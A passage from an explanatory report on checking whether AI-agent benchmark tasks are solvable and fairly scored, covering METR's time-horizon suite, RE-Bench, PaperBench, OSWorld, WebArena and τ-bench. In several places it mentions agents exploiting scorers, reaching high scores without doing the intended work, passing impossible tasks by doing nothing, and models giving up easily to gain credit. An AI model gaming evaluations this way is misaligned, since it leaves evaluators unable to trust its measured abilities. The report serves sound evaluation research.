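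Honest human attempts rarely expose shortcuts, and agents have far more opportunities to find them because METR runs agents on each task many more times. Kwa and colleagues tested more than ten models on the tasks, with about eight runs per task for most of them. A typical task therefore had at least 80 agent runs, compared with an average of fewer than five human attempts per HCAST task.

Many of the 55 changes were probably small, so they don't mean that a third of the suite was unusable. Of the 40 redefined tasks, 27 kept their old estimate of how long a person needs, probably because METR made only slight changes, such as clarifying a sentence or correcting the scorer, that left the work much the same. The new time horizons also generally fell within the old margins of error, although changes to the suite and random variation moved some models' estimates considerably. GPT-5's, for instance,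 rose by 55%.

METR writes that it still often has to restart evaluations of new models because its infrastructure breaks or the tasks need fixing. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may have exploited the scorer. Several people then review these runs and decide whether to change the scores.

### What contractors lack and maintainers know

A person's success also depends on how much they already know about the project. To measure this, METR took five issues from one of its own code repositories and compared how long they took the maintainers, who look after that code, with how long they took outside contractors. It split one issue into two parts. Maintainers judged the contractors' work as they would an ordinary pull request. Kwa and colleagues report both times for four pieces of work:

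| Work | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Verdict on the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stops because a file is missing | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | Ready to merge |
| Add missing weights to a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | Needed minor changes before merging |
| One part of the split issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | Ready to merge |
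| Write simple comments in 10 Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | Could be merged despite small flaws |

The contractors were about 5 to 18 times slower. They often didn't know the tools and techniques in the code, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (DVC is a tool for managing data files). But three of the four results were good enough to merge, so in those cases the missing context mostly just slowed the contractors down.

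In the statistical task, missing context may also have affected the result. The issue contains only a short title and one sentence, according to which a calculation "does not reweight runs". A maintainer knows which weights the project uses elsewhere and why, but the contractor had to find this out. The maintainers did not accept the contractor's work without changes. One attempt is not enough to determine whether the issue lacked essential information or the contractor overlooked something in the code.

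These results are a further reason not to use maintainers as testers. An outsider's position is more like the agent's, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors' times fitted the agents' success rates better than maintainers' times did. The match isn't exact, because agents usually knew the tools that puzzled contractors but struggled with the larger context of the code. None of about 30 agent runs completed the task of writing comments in 10 files.

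Maintainers may still be the best people to judge finished work. When different maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. They also took 3.5 minutes per solution, while contractors took 8. But maintainers may mark down a solution for missing a requirement that only they know. If they re-judge work that a scorer rejected, they should therefore have to point to the sentence in the instructions, or the place in the code, where a competent newcomer could have found the requirement.

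METR's contractors also attempted some tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and took longer on the easiest ones than OpenAI's reviewers had estimated. This may be partly because the reviewers were asked to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, while the contractors started without that preparation. The difference shows that people who read a task and its solution can misjudge what an attempt will involve, but it doesn't show that the tasks are faulty.

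### The dispute over estimated times

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, written by an HCAST contributor, criticizes how METR estimated the length of the contributor's task. The contributor had to recruit a playtester, and both earned more if the reported hours were higher. No baseliner completed the task successfully, so METR's estimate relied mainly on those hours. The contributor vouches for the playtester's honesty but objects to an arrangement that rewards exaggeration. METR also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 in its data.

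Without a successful baseline, METR also had no independent check on whether the playtester had relied on explanations missing from the instructions.

The contributor then repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks and found that the overall trend hardly changed. This may be because most of these tasks were so hard that no model had solved them, so it made little difference whether METR listed them at 10 hours or 18. The contributor warned that this would change once models could solve such tasks, unless METR did another round of baselining.

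In the discussion below the post, a METR author replied that the team had made as few tasks as possible while keeping the margins of error acceptable. METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining, plus additional money on infrastructure and payments for new tasks. The author wished every task had a baseline but expected METR to move to other methods before that happened. In another reply, METR stressed that it was more confident in the existence of an exponential trend than in the exact time horizon of any model.

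Kwa and colleagues' baselines took 2,529 hours. If the $150,000 covers the same work, METR paid about $59 an hour, or about $520 for each successful HCAST attempt. The earlier estimate of over a million dollars for 3,200 hours of work on very long tasks works out to more than $300 an hour. Specialists who can spend several days on one problem probably cost more than METR's original contractors, but a gap this large makes any forecast of baselining costs uncertain.

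METR has also defended its use of few baselines on statistical grounds. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, notes that adding random errors to the human times barely changed the results. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, so moderate errors have little effect on the overall trend. The author concedes a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks lack baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

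An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, but that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

A failed attempt can be evidence of how long a task takes. If someone works on a sound task for six hours without finishing, the task probably takes that person more than six hours. But the six hours are no evidence of the task's length if the task is impossible, and little evidence of its difficulty if the person gave up out of boredom. Recordings could help separate these cases before anyone includes the failures in a calculation.

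A trend can also remain accurate when some of the tasks behind it are faulty, so these defences don't show that individual tasks are sound. How many faults are acceptable depends on the benchmark's purpose. The METR author points out that far fewer than 1% of tasks can be broken or mislabelled if the aim is to measure which tasks a model completes 99% of the time. If faults limited every model to a 98% success rate, even a very capable model would have a measured horizon of zero at the 99% level.

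### Tasks that take longer than a working day

Measured human attempts are rarest for the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that METR expects to take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite. But only 5 of them have a measured human time, down from 6, so METR relies on estimates for the other 26.

People may still have completed the 26 tasks. METR added new tasks only after they passed its quality checks, and its original claim that people had completed every task also covered long ones. But the expedited runs METR accepts for very long tasks are a weaker check than a full attempt. Long tasks need checking at least as much as short ones, because they give an author more chances to leave out a requirement.

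The contributor's warning became more relevant in 2026, as models began to solve tasks of this length. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that estimates for the latest models had become much noisier because the suite had few very long tasks and their human times were more often guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

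The original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. An estimated length is not evidence that anyone can complete a task as written, so these tasks need a separate check of solvability.

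The update also included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Human attempts could help interpret that result. METR could ask outside experts to design evaluations from the same instructions, then have its researchers score all the designs without knowing who wrote each one. If the researchers considered any of the experts' designs useful, that would show the task is possible. If they rejected those designs too, METR would have reason to check whether the instructions explain what the judges consider useful.

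## Open-ended research tasks: RE-Bench and PaperBench

Some research tasks are scored by how good the result is, with a number instead of a pass or fail. For example, an agent might have to make a program run faster or reproduce as much of a scientific paper as it can. Such a task is solvable if a skilled person can make measurable progress in the time allowed, and it is fairly scored if better work earns a higher score. A task can be solvable even if nobody has reached the top of the scale, which is the case on some benchmarks.

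### Room for improvement

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced in 2024, has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In one of them, Optimise LLM Foundry, the goal is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for the model of that name, reports that the script initially takes 300 seconds and that a human reference solution takes 94.

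That gap of 206 seconds is wide enough to measure progress. If the script's running time varied randomly by 5 seconds between runs, the variation would be about 2% of the gap and would hardly affect the score. If the original script had taken 100 seconds, the gap would be only 6 seconds and the same variation would cover most of it, so the score would mostly measure luck even though the task would still be possible.

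Human attempts can expose this problem if developers record the score throughout each attempt. If several experts improve the program in ways that should matter but their scores don't change, the task probably has too little room for improvement or a scorer that measures the wrong thing. If their scores rise as they work, the scale responds to effort, at least up to the highest score they reached.

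Most RE-Bench tasks also have a scoring function that shows how good the current solution is, as Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) note in *PaperBench*. This makes ambiguous instructions less harmful, because someone who misunderstands the goal can see that the score isn't rising and try another reading. In SWE-bench, by contrast, the tests stay hidden until the end. But people and agents can also use the feedback to look for ways to raise the RE-Bench score without doing the intended work.

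### Turning seconds into a score

To compare tasks measured in different units, researchers convert each raw result to a common scale. A human-normalised score usually assigns 1 to a human reference result. For Optimise LLM Foundry, there are at least three reasonable ways to do this, and they treat the same work quite differently:

| Running time | Share of the 206 seconds saved | The same on a logarithmic scale | Speed relative to the reference |
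|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds (original script) | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 200 seconds | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 94 seconds (human reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 47 seconds (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.23 | 1.60 | 2 |

The second column divides the time saved by the 206 seconds that the reference solution saves, so cutting the time to 200 seconds scores 100 / 206 = 0.49. The logarithmic score rises by the same amount each time the running time halves. For 47 seconds, it is log(300/47) / log(300/94) = 1.60. The last column divides the reference time by the new time. Google DeepMind describes Gemini's result as double the human-normalised baseline, which fits the last column.

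The choice of scale affects whether a score can help show that a task is solvable. On the relative-speed scale, someone who changes nothing scores 0.31, so a score above zero doesn't show progress. On the other two scales it does, if the improvement exceeds random variation. Developers should therefore publish the starting score and the raw results alongside the normalised ones.

A reference solution that runs in 94 seconds proves that this speed is possible, but the person who wrote it may have had more than eight hours or known the script well. Timed expert attempts can show whether a newcomer can reach the same speed in eight hours.

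### When the average human result is the pass mark

METR needed to score RE-Bench attempts as pass or fail for its time-horizon calculations. On most of its other tasks, contractors aimed for a target score, but METR told RE-Bench's experts to get the best result they could. Kwa and colleagues therefore set each task's length at eight hours and used the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours as the pass mark. Their table of human times covers six of the seven RE-Bench tasks.

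This cut-off works for comparing agents with people, but it can't show that a task is solvable. At least one person in any group scores at or above the group's average, so someone always passes. If the environment is broken and every expert scores 0, the average is 0 and they all pass. Checking solvability requires comparing the experts' scores with the starting score.

For the same reason, an expert falling below the average doesn't show that the task is faulty. Three of the five experts in the group with the working environment fell below it, although even the weakest made some progress.

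A single cut-off also hides agents' progress. Kwa and colleagues note that models' partial progress on RE-Bench usually counted as 0 because the models of the time were below human level. An agent that cut the running time from 300 seconds to 150 might have received the same 0 as one that never got the script to run. The original scores are better for finding broken tasks because they distinguish between these two results.

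### How PaperBench turns a paper into a task

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent gets the paper and a page of clarifications, and has to write all the code itself without looking at the paper's original code. It submits the code with a script that runs every experiment. The evaluators run that script on a fresh machine so an agent can't get credit for results it merely typed in.

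Research papers aren't written as instructions, so Starace and colleagues took several steps to make the tasks clear and feasible. They excluded papers that lacked enough detail to replicate or that required several networked machines, closed AI models or new data from human participants. They then asked 42 authors for help, and 20 agreed.

Two research engineers drafted a rubric for each paper, and colleagues reviewed the draft several times. One of the paper's authors then checked it and answered questions about unclear methods or results. Agents receive clarifications based on those answers. The process took many tens of hours of work per paper.

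Each rubric is a tree that divides the whole replication into parts, and those parts into requirements specific enough to pass or fail. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 of these requirements in total. Each item has a weight, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it. In a made-up rubric, setting up the data has weight 1, implementing the method 3, and matching the results 2. A submission that sets up the data, meets two of three equally weighted requirements for the method, and matches no results scores (1 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 50%.

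The individual requirements are of three types:

- **Code development:** the submitted code appears to implement something correctly.
- **Execution:** a particular experiment actually ran.
- **Result match:** the outcome agrees with the paper.

Agents don't see the rubric, so a rubric requirement can be unfair in the same way as a hidden test. For example, one rubric requires a program to sort reward values into 32 bins using a specific formula. That is fair only if the paper or the clarifications give the formula, because otherwise someone who chooses another sensible method loses credit.

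Having a paper's author check the rubric helps ensure that it reflects what the researchers did, and the engineers' questions added an outsider's view. But this review did not involve attempting the task.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of their rubrics would have been equally valid. Different weights could give the same submission a different score. A score of 40% therefore means that a submission earned 40% of the credit under one reasonable set of weights, not necessarily that it completed 40% of the work.

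PaperBench also has no reference solution that earns full marks. The original authors' code is often incomplete or buggy, and it doesn't include the script that PaperBench requires, so Starace and colleagues don't expect it to score 100%. The construction process doesn't show that one submission can meet all the requirements for a paper.

### What the machine-learning PhDs achieved

For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working towards one. They came from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Cornell, and had passed a CV screening and a technical test. Participants made three independent attempts at each of four papers, 12 in total, so at least some of them worked on more than one paper.

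Participants got the same paper and clarifications as the agents and nearly the same instructions. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and recorded their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, the researchers graded all three attempts at a paper and extended only the best one.

Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, both of which made success more likely. These conditions matter little for showing that the work is possible, but they make the result a poor measure of what a typical expert could do alone.

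The hardware also differed. Agents had an A10 graphics processor, but there weren't enough A10s, so four human attempts used the more powerful A100. The final scripts still had to run on an A10. Starace and colleagues expected the effect on scores to be insignificant, although the faster processor could have let those participants try more ideas in the same time.

After 48 hours of work, the best human attempts at three of the papers averaged 41.4%. This average excludes the fourth paper because the attempt at it ended after 24 hours. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same three papers. It was ahead of the humans at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The humans' scores rose slowly at the start, perhaps because they were still reading, and overtook o1's after about 24 hours.

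Human scores kept rising as people did more work, as they should with a sound continuous scorer. The human attempts also show that some of the requirements remaining after o1's early plateau were possible to meet. If only o1 had been tested, that plateau might have suggested that they were impossible.

### What a partial score proves

No one completed a replication in PaperBench's human test runs. The best attempts earned about 41% of the credit on three papers within 48 hours, so that much is achievable, but the other 59% could be difficult, badly specified or impossible.

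The separate scores for each type of requirement show where most of the uncertainty lies:

| Type of requirement | Best human attempts, three papers |
|---|---|
| Code development | 72.4% |
| Execution | 20.4% |
| Result match | 8.9% |

Participants wrote most of the required code but ran only a small part of the required experiments. Results can't match the paper's until the experiments have run, so much of the missing credit for results was probably lost at that stage. The 8.9% score for matching results is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the papers can be replicated, because more than 90% of that credit remains untested.

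The code-development score is also less certain than it looks. A judge awards this credit by reading the code, and Starace and colleagues note that code usually can't be shown to be correct without running it. When they compared PaperBench's standard judge, an AI model, with human graders, it scored 0.94 for result matches but only 0.72 for code, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. If the judge gives credit by mistake, a requirement can look achievable when nobody has met it.

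Checking the judge by hand is slow, because grading a single attempt takes an expert tens of hours. Developers could instead re-grade a random sample of requirements, along with those that every participant failed, where the rubric is most likely to be faulty.

A partial human score also leaves it uncertain how close an agent came to the highest achievable score. Let a be the agent's score, h the best human score, and U the highest score anyone could reach under the same conditions. U is unknown but lies between h and 1. If the agent scores no higher than the best human, its share of the achievable score, a / U, therefore lies between a and a / h.

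For o1, a is 26.6% and h is 41.4%. It therefore achieved between 27% of what could be done, if a perfect score is possible, and 64%, if the human score is already the maximum. This range assumes that the grading is right and ignores the difference in working time (o1's longest run lasted 36 hours).

The best single attempt can understate how much of a task people have shown to be possible. Suppose a rubric has 100 equally weighted requirements, and one person meets requirements 1 to 40 while another meets 31 to 65. The best score is 40%, but together they have shown that 65 requirements can be met, though not all in one attempt. Developers could report, for each requirement, whether anyone has met it. This would use all 12 of PaperBench's human attempts and identify the requirements that no one has yet shown can be met.

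A full replication would also test the time limit for the final script. Starace and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours, which was enough for every submission, but the agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average. A submission that ran all the experiments might need much longer.

The other 16 papers had no human attempts. The average for three papers can't show whether one of those 16 has a missing dataset or a requirement that contradicts the paper.

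### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

RE-Bench is now of little use for judging whether the best models can match human experts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page that compiles pass rates from METR's published records, lists o1-preview at 1%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 97%. In its February report, METR described its whole time-horizon suite, which includes RE-Bench, as nearly saturated.

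These passes are further evidence that the tasks are solvable, if the agents did the intended work and didn't just exploit the scorer's feedback.

The original scores still distinguish between models that all pass. Google DeepMind reports an average human-normalised score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's time of 47 seconds on Optimise LLM Foundry also shows that the human reference solution was well short of the limit. A human result on an open-ended task is a lower bound on the best achievable result, and a later agent can raise it.

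The average score and the pass rate can give different impressions. Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.04 suggests that it did slightly better than the human reference, but it passed only 35% of its runs in the records that Stanford AIMS Lab compiled. The two evaluations probably used different agent set-ups and cut-offs, and a few very high scores can raise an average above 1 even if most runs fall short.

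PaperBench's comparison with humans is now mainly of historical interest. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey published in September, found no later results for it and warned that one-off tests show only how models performed at the time. However, researchers have run newer agents on the full benchmark. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its comparison on all 20 papers, and reports that each evaluation costs about $832, which limits how often researchers can repeat it.

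Newer models may also have learned some of the solutions in training, because the original code for almost all the papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect the models they tested but warned that it could affect later ones.

UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) fills one of PaperBench's gaps. It has 93 replication tasks in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. For each task, an expert built a private reference workflow and ran it again from a clean copy of the final environment, under the same limits as the agents. The developers also scored successful, partly successful and invalid workflows to check that the rubric gave better work a higher score.

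The best agent earned an average of 59% of the credit but scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the tasks, no agent scored above 90%. Because of the expert's workflow, these 71 tasks are less likely to be impossible than the untested parts of PaperBench. They could still be underspecified, since the two other experts who checked each task for fairness did not attempt it.

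Other benchmarks measure progress towards a theoretical maximum instead of a human result. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 AI research and development tasks. The benchmark scores an agent by how much of the gap it closes between a working baseline and the best possible score. On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that solves 74% closes (74 − 11) / (100 − 11) = 71% of the gap.

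This scale has the advantage that no agent can exceed its top, but the top may be out of reach for everyone, for example when it means predicting text without any error. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closes 29.7% of the gap on average, and no model averages more than 6.2% on the tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Expert attempts at those tasks would help show whether 6.2% is a poor result or close to what the time and hardware allow.

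## Computer-use, web and customer-service tasks

Many benchmarks test agents on everyday computer work, such as looking up an order in an online shop, formatting a slide or changing a customer's flight. Most of these tasks take a person only a few minutes, so human test runs cost much less than they do for software or research tasks. The test runs still miss many faults, because these tasks have many acceptable outcomes and live websites keep changing afterwards.

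### How scorers judge everyday tasks

The web benchmark WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of an online shop, a shop-management system, a discussion forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of checking a written answer. The scorer can require an exact match with the reference answer, look for the reference answer anywhere in the response, or ask a language model whether the two mean the same.

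One WebArena task is to find the customer who has cancelled the most orders. Its scorer accepts only the exact answer "Samantha Jones", so the reply "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails. A scorer that only looked for the name would accept that reply, but also a list of every customer in the shop. Zhu and colleagues estimate that loose matching and an untested AI judge inflate agents' WebArena results by 1.4% to 5.2%.

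When a task requires changing something on a site, the scorer finds the relevant page or record and looks for keywords. In one task, the agent has to post a question about "whether I need a car in NYC". The scorer checks that the newest post is in the right forum and contains "a car in NYC". Someone who posts "Do I need a car in New York?" would ask the same question but fail the check.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks on a virtual computer with ordinary applications, including a spreadsheet, an image editor and a browser. Its scorers extract a file, a setting or a web page from the computer and compare it with the expected result. This is difficult when several results are acceptable. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, gives the example of joining two data files when the instructions don't mention the header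 rows, so it is reasonable to keep either both headers or only one.

### Who attempted the tasks

Five computer science graduate students attempted 170 WebArena tasks and succeeded on 78.24% of them, taking 110 seconds on average. Each task came from a different template, an instruction with blanks that the developers filled in several ways. WebArena has 241 templates, so the students attempted no tasks from 71 of them.

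The published percentages correspond to 133 successes and 37 failures. Zhou and colleagues examined the recordings and attributed half of the failures to misread instructions, incomplete answers and unfinished work. Their examples include giving the travel distance instead of the travel time, and giving a name without the email address. In the other half, the students strayed further from the task.

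OSWorld's developers used human attempts twice. First, two authors who had not written a given task tried to complete it and reported unclear instructions, crashes and scoring errors, much as in METR's quality-assurance runs. Then computer science students who had seen neither the tasks nor the software attempted all 369 tasks and completed 267 (72.36%).

The students did much worse on tasks that took longer. The numbers of tasks and failures below follow from the published percentages.

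| Time a person took | Tasks | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 106 | 84.91% | 16 |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 148 | 81.08% | 28 |
| Over 3 minutes | 115 | 49.57% | 58 |

Unfamiliar software could explain this pattern, since a student who has never used an image editor will be slow and make mistakes. Faulty tasks could too, because someone stuck on an impossible task also takes a long time. Xie and colleagues mention that people often make careless errors in repetitive work such as copying and pasting, but don't say how many of the 102 failures had this cause.

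### Human error or faulty tasks?

Some researchers have treated the human success rate as the share of tasks that are possible. *WebATLAS* (2025), which presents a web agent, says that many WebArena tasks "cannot be performed" and cites the 78% figure. The recordings don't support this, since a student who leaves out an email address has failed a task that was possible. The students in Xie and colleagues' study succeeded on 88% of the 100 WebArena tasks they attempted. The two groups worked on different samples, but the ten-point difference suggests that the rate depends partly on who takes the test.

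Some of the human failures on WebArena may have been scoring errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewers examined 23 WebArena runs scored as failures and found that the agent had completed the task in 5 of them. If the same share applied to the students' 37 failures, about 8 would have been correct, raising the students' success rate from 78% to 83%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and agents make different mistakes from people. Zhou and colleagues list no scoring errors among the students' failures, but they wrote the tasks and may not have questioned their own reading of them.

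Later work confirms that WebArena's instructions and scorers needed repair. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which extends the benchmark, reports that vague instructions often cause reasonable answers to be marked wrong. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, describes corrections of errors ranging from typos to logical contradictions that affected the results. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the search for matching text with comparisons that allow for different formats. For tasks that change a site, its scorers check the site's underlying data.

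OSWorld also needed extensive repairs, even though the original team had already spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. About ten people worked for two months on more than 300 reported problems before releasing OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. XLANG Lab mostly changed the scorers and left the instructions alone where possible, to keep old and new scores comparable.

Two attempts per task are too few to find every acceptable solution. If one person in ten would choose a method that the scorer wrongly rejects, both testers will miss the fault 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Many runs by different agents are more likely to include the unusual method. In one OSWorld task, the developers thought that changing the background of a code editor was impossible until a model did it with an extension.

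Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the repairs and found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One author inspected every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Some errors make correct work fail. For example, the instructions for one car-rental task give only the dates, but the scorer also requires pick-up and return at noon. Other errors let poor work pass. One task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%, and the scorer would accept a zoom level of 10%.

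The students scored 27.6 percentage points below 100% on OSWorld, and the available figures aren't enough to tell how much of that gap came from faulty tasks and how much from human error. If 10% of the tasks had faults that made everyone fail, those faults would account for 10 points and human error for about 18. But some of the errors Epoch AI found help people pass, and the students worked on the original version, which had many more faults.

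Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the tasks, because people passed the other 72%. But people also pass ambiguous tasks when they happen to choose the accepted reading, so the true share could be higher. For example, one task asks for the first text box on a slide to be aligned to the right. One Epoch AI reviewer thought it was fatally unclear whether to move the box or the text inside it, while the other guessed the intended meaning correctly.

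Re-judging the students' failed attempts would answer this directly. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) sets out rules for re-judging agents' failed runs that would also work for people's. Reviewers overturn a failure only if the recorded environment or the final answer shows the requested result. They accept equivalent formats, harmless extra text and a different order if the task didn't specify one, but reject half-completed forms and answers without evidence. A second reviewer judges unclear cases.

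Comparisons between agents and people on OSWorld will remain uncertain until someone does this. XLANG Lab reported that the best agent had reached 84.4% of human performance, a figure it got by dividing the agent's 60.76% on the repaired tasks by the students' 72% on the original ones. If a third of the students' failures came from faults the team has since fixed, the students would have scored about 82% on the repaired tasks, and the agent would have reached only 74% of human performance.

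### A study of 150 failed runs

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026) looked for such errors in five benchmarks: OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks involving images), WorkArena (office workflows) and AssistantBench (questions about the open web). The researchers sampled 150 runs that the benchmarks had scored as failures.

Two AI models labelled each run independently, using the recorded reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed and 30 on which they had agreed.

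| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) |

Altogether, 15.3% of the failures were not the agent's fault (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). On the 104 runs that all the reviewers labelled, though, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one AI model to 20.2% according to one of the human groups.

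The 4.7% is a share of failed runs, not of tasks. At this rate, an agent that fails 40% of its runs would fail about 2% of all its runs because of broken tasks. The study sampled only failures, so it doesn't measure how often runs were wrongly marked as passes.

When the two AI models reviewed the runs without screenshots, one found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Developers who want to re-judge human attempts should therefore save screenshots as well as the final answer.

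### Why a human pass carries a date

The seven runs on broken tasks include two quite different problems. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level, but the virtual computer had no battery. A human tester would have quickly discovered this on the virtual computer, but could have completed the task on a laptop without noticing the problem.

The five AssistantBench failures came from CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. A person could have passed these tasks before those obstacles appeared, and might still pass some now, because people can solve CAPTCHAs that stop an agent. XLANG Lab also found sites that blocked certain IP addresses or countries. Human testers should therefore use the agent's connection as well as its software, or they may reach pages that the agent can't.

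Sometimes a task remains solvable but its scorer stops working. In one OSWorld task, the goal is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the next weekend, and the scorer checks for particular elements at fixed positions on the TripAdvisor page. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, a person can find the right hotel and still be marked as failing. Zhu and colleagues found 13 broken tasks among 46 in OSWorld's Chrome section, and scorers broken by website changes were the main problem.

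OSWorld appeared in April 2024, and Zhu and colleagues published their finding in 2025. If the 13 tasks broke at a steady rate over about a year, nearly 3% of the tasks still working broke each month. At that rate, about 15% of a new set of similar tasks would be broken after six months, even if people had passed every one on release day.

Xie and colleagues had anticipated that some correct answers would change. For a question about a paper's citation count, for instance, their scorer fetches the current number from the web when scoring the answer. This keeps the reference answer up to date, but the fetching program can break when the website changes.

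*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* advises developers to replay a representative sample of tasks before release to confirm that they are solvable as shipped. It also recommends giving the tasks, environments and scorers a shared version number and retiring outdated tasks. A replay would probably have caught the missing battery if that task was in the sample. It couldn't have caught a CAPTCHA that a website added months later, so tasks on live websites need repeated checks.

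XLANG Lab has tried to make OSWorld's live tasks last longer. It marks tasks whose websites are likely to change, checks web addresses instead of page layouts, and has replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones. Replacing a site solves the access problem, but a human's earlier success on the old site is weak evidence that the task is solvable and well specified on the new one.

WebArena avoids this kind of change by running its own copies of the websites, which developers can reset after each task. A human pass stays valid as long as the copies, instructions and scorer stay the same. However, the copies gradually become less like the real web.

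Human checks will take more time to repeat as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes OSWorld's successor, which has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. If the average is close to the median, one attempt at every task takes around 170 hours. The same calculation gives about 11 hours for the original 369 tasks. An agent must also pass all of a task's many checkpoints to complete it. If a task had 20 checkpoints and each independently rejected 1% of correct work, 18% of perfect attempts would fail.

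### Passing by doing nothing

Customer-service benchmarks have a different weakness. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up or change records in a company's database. On the deliberately impossible tasks, which make up 38% of the airline section, the scorer counts an unchanged database as correct.

Zhu and colleagues' agent, which returns only empty responses, passes all of these. It therefore scores higher than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which passed 35% of the airline tasks. It would also pass 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks. A few other tasks require specific text from the database, and an agent can pass those by copying out the whole database.

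An ordinary human attempt wouldn't reveal the fault. A careful tester asked to change a non-refundable ticket would look it up and refuse, and the scorer would correctly record a pass.

The fault makes scores very hard to interpret. An agent that passes 50% of the airline tasks may have solved anywhere from 19% to 81% of the solvable ones. The figure is 19% (12 of every 62) if it passed all the impossible tasks, perhaps by giving up easily, and 81% (50 of every 62) if it failed them all because it made forbidden changes.

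OSWorld has a milder version of this problem. Thirty of its tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by declaring them impossible. An agent that did this for every task would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 results for AI models in the original paper. Xie and colleagues noticed that some models gave up easily and gained credit this way.

Human results on impossible tasks need the same caution. The WebArena percentages imply that the students attempted seven such tasks and passed all of them. But the students, like the agents, were instructed to answer "N/A" if a task seemed impossible, so a student who gave up for the wrong reason would also have passed.

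Developers can find this fault with little effort by running one agent that does nothing and another that returns everything it can find. Any task that either agent passes needs a closer look. Developers can also require agents to give a reason when they refuse a task. According to *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's documentation for the repaired benchmark, agents must now choose a specific code, such as one for missing information or one for denied permission. An empty response no longer counts as a correct refusal, although an agent could still guess the code.

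### Aiming human attempts at the tasks every model fails

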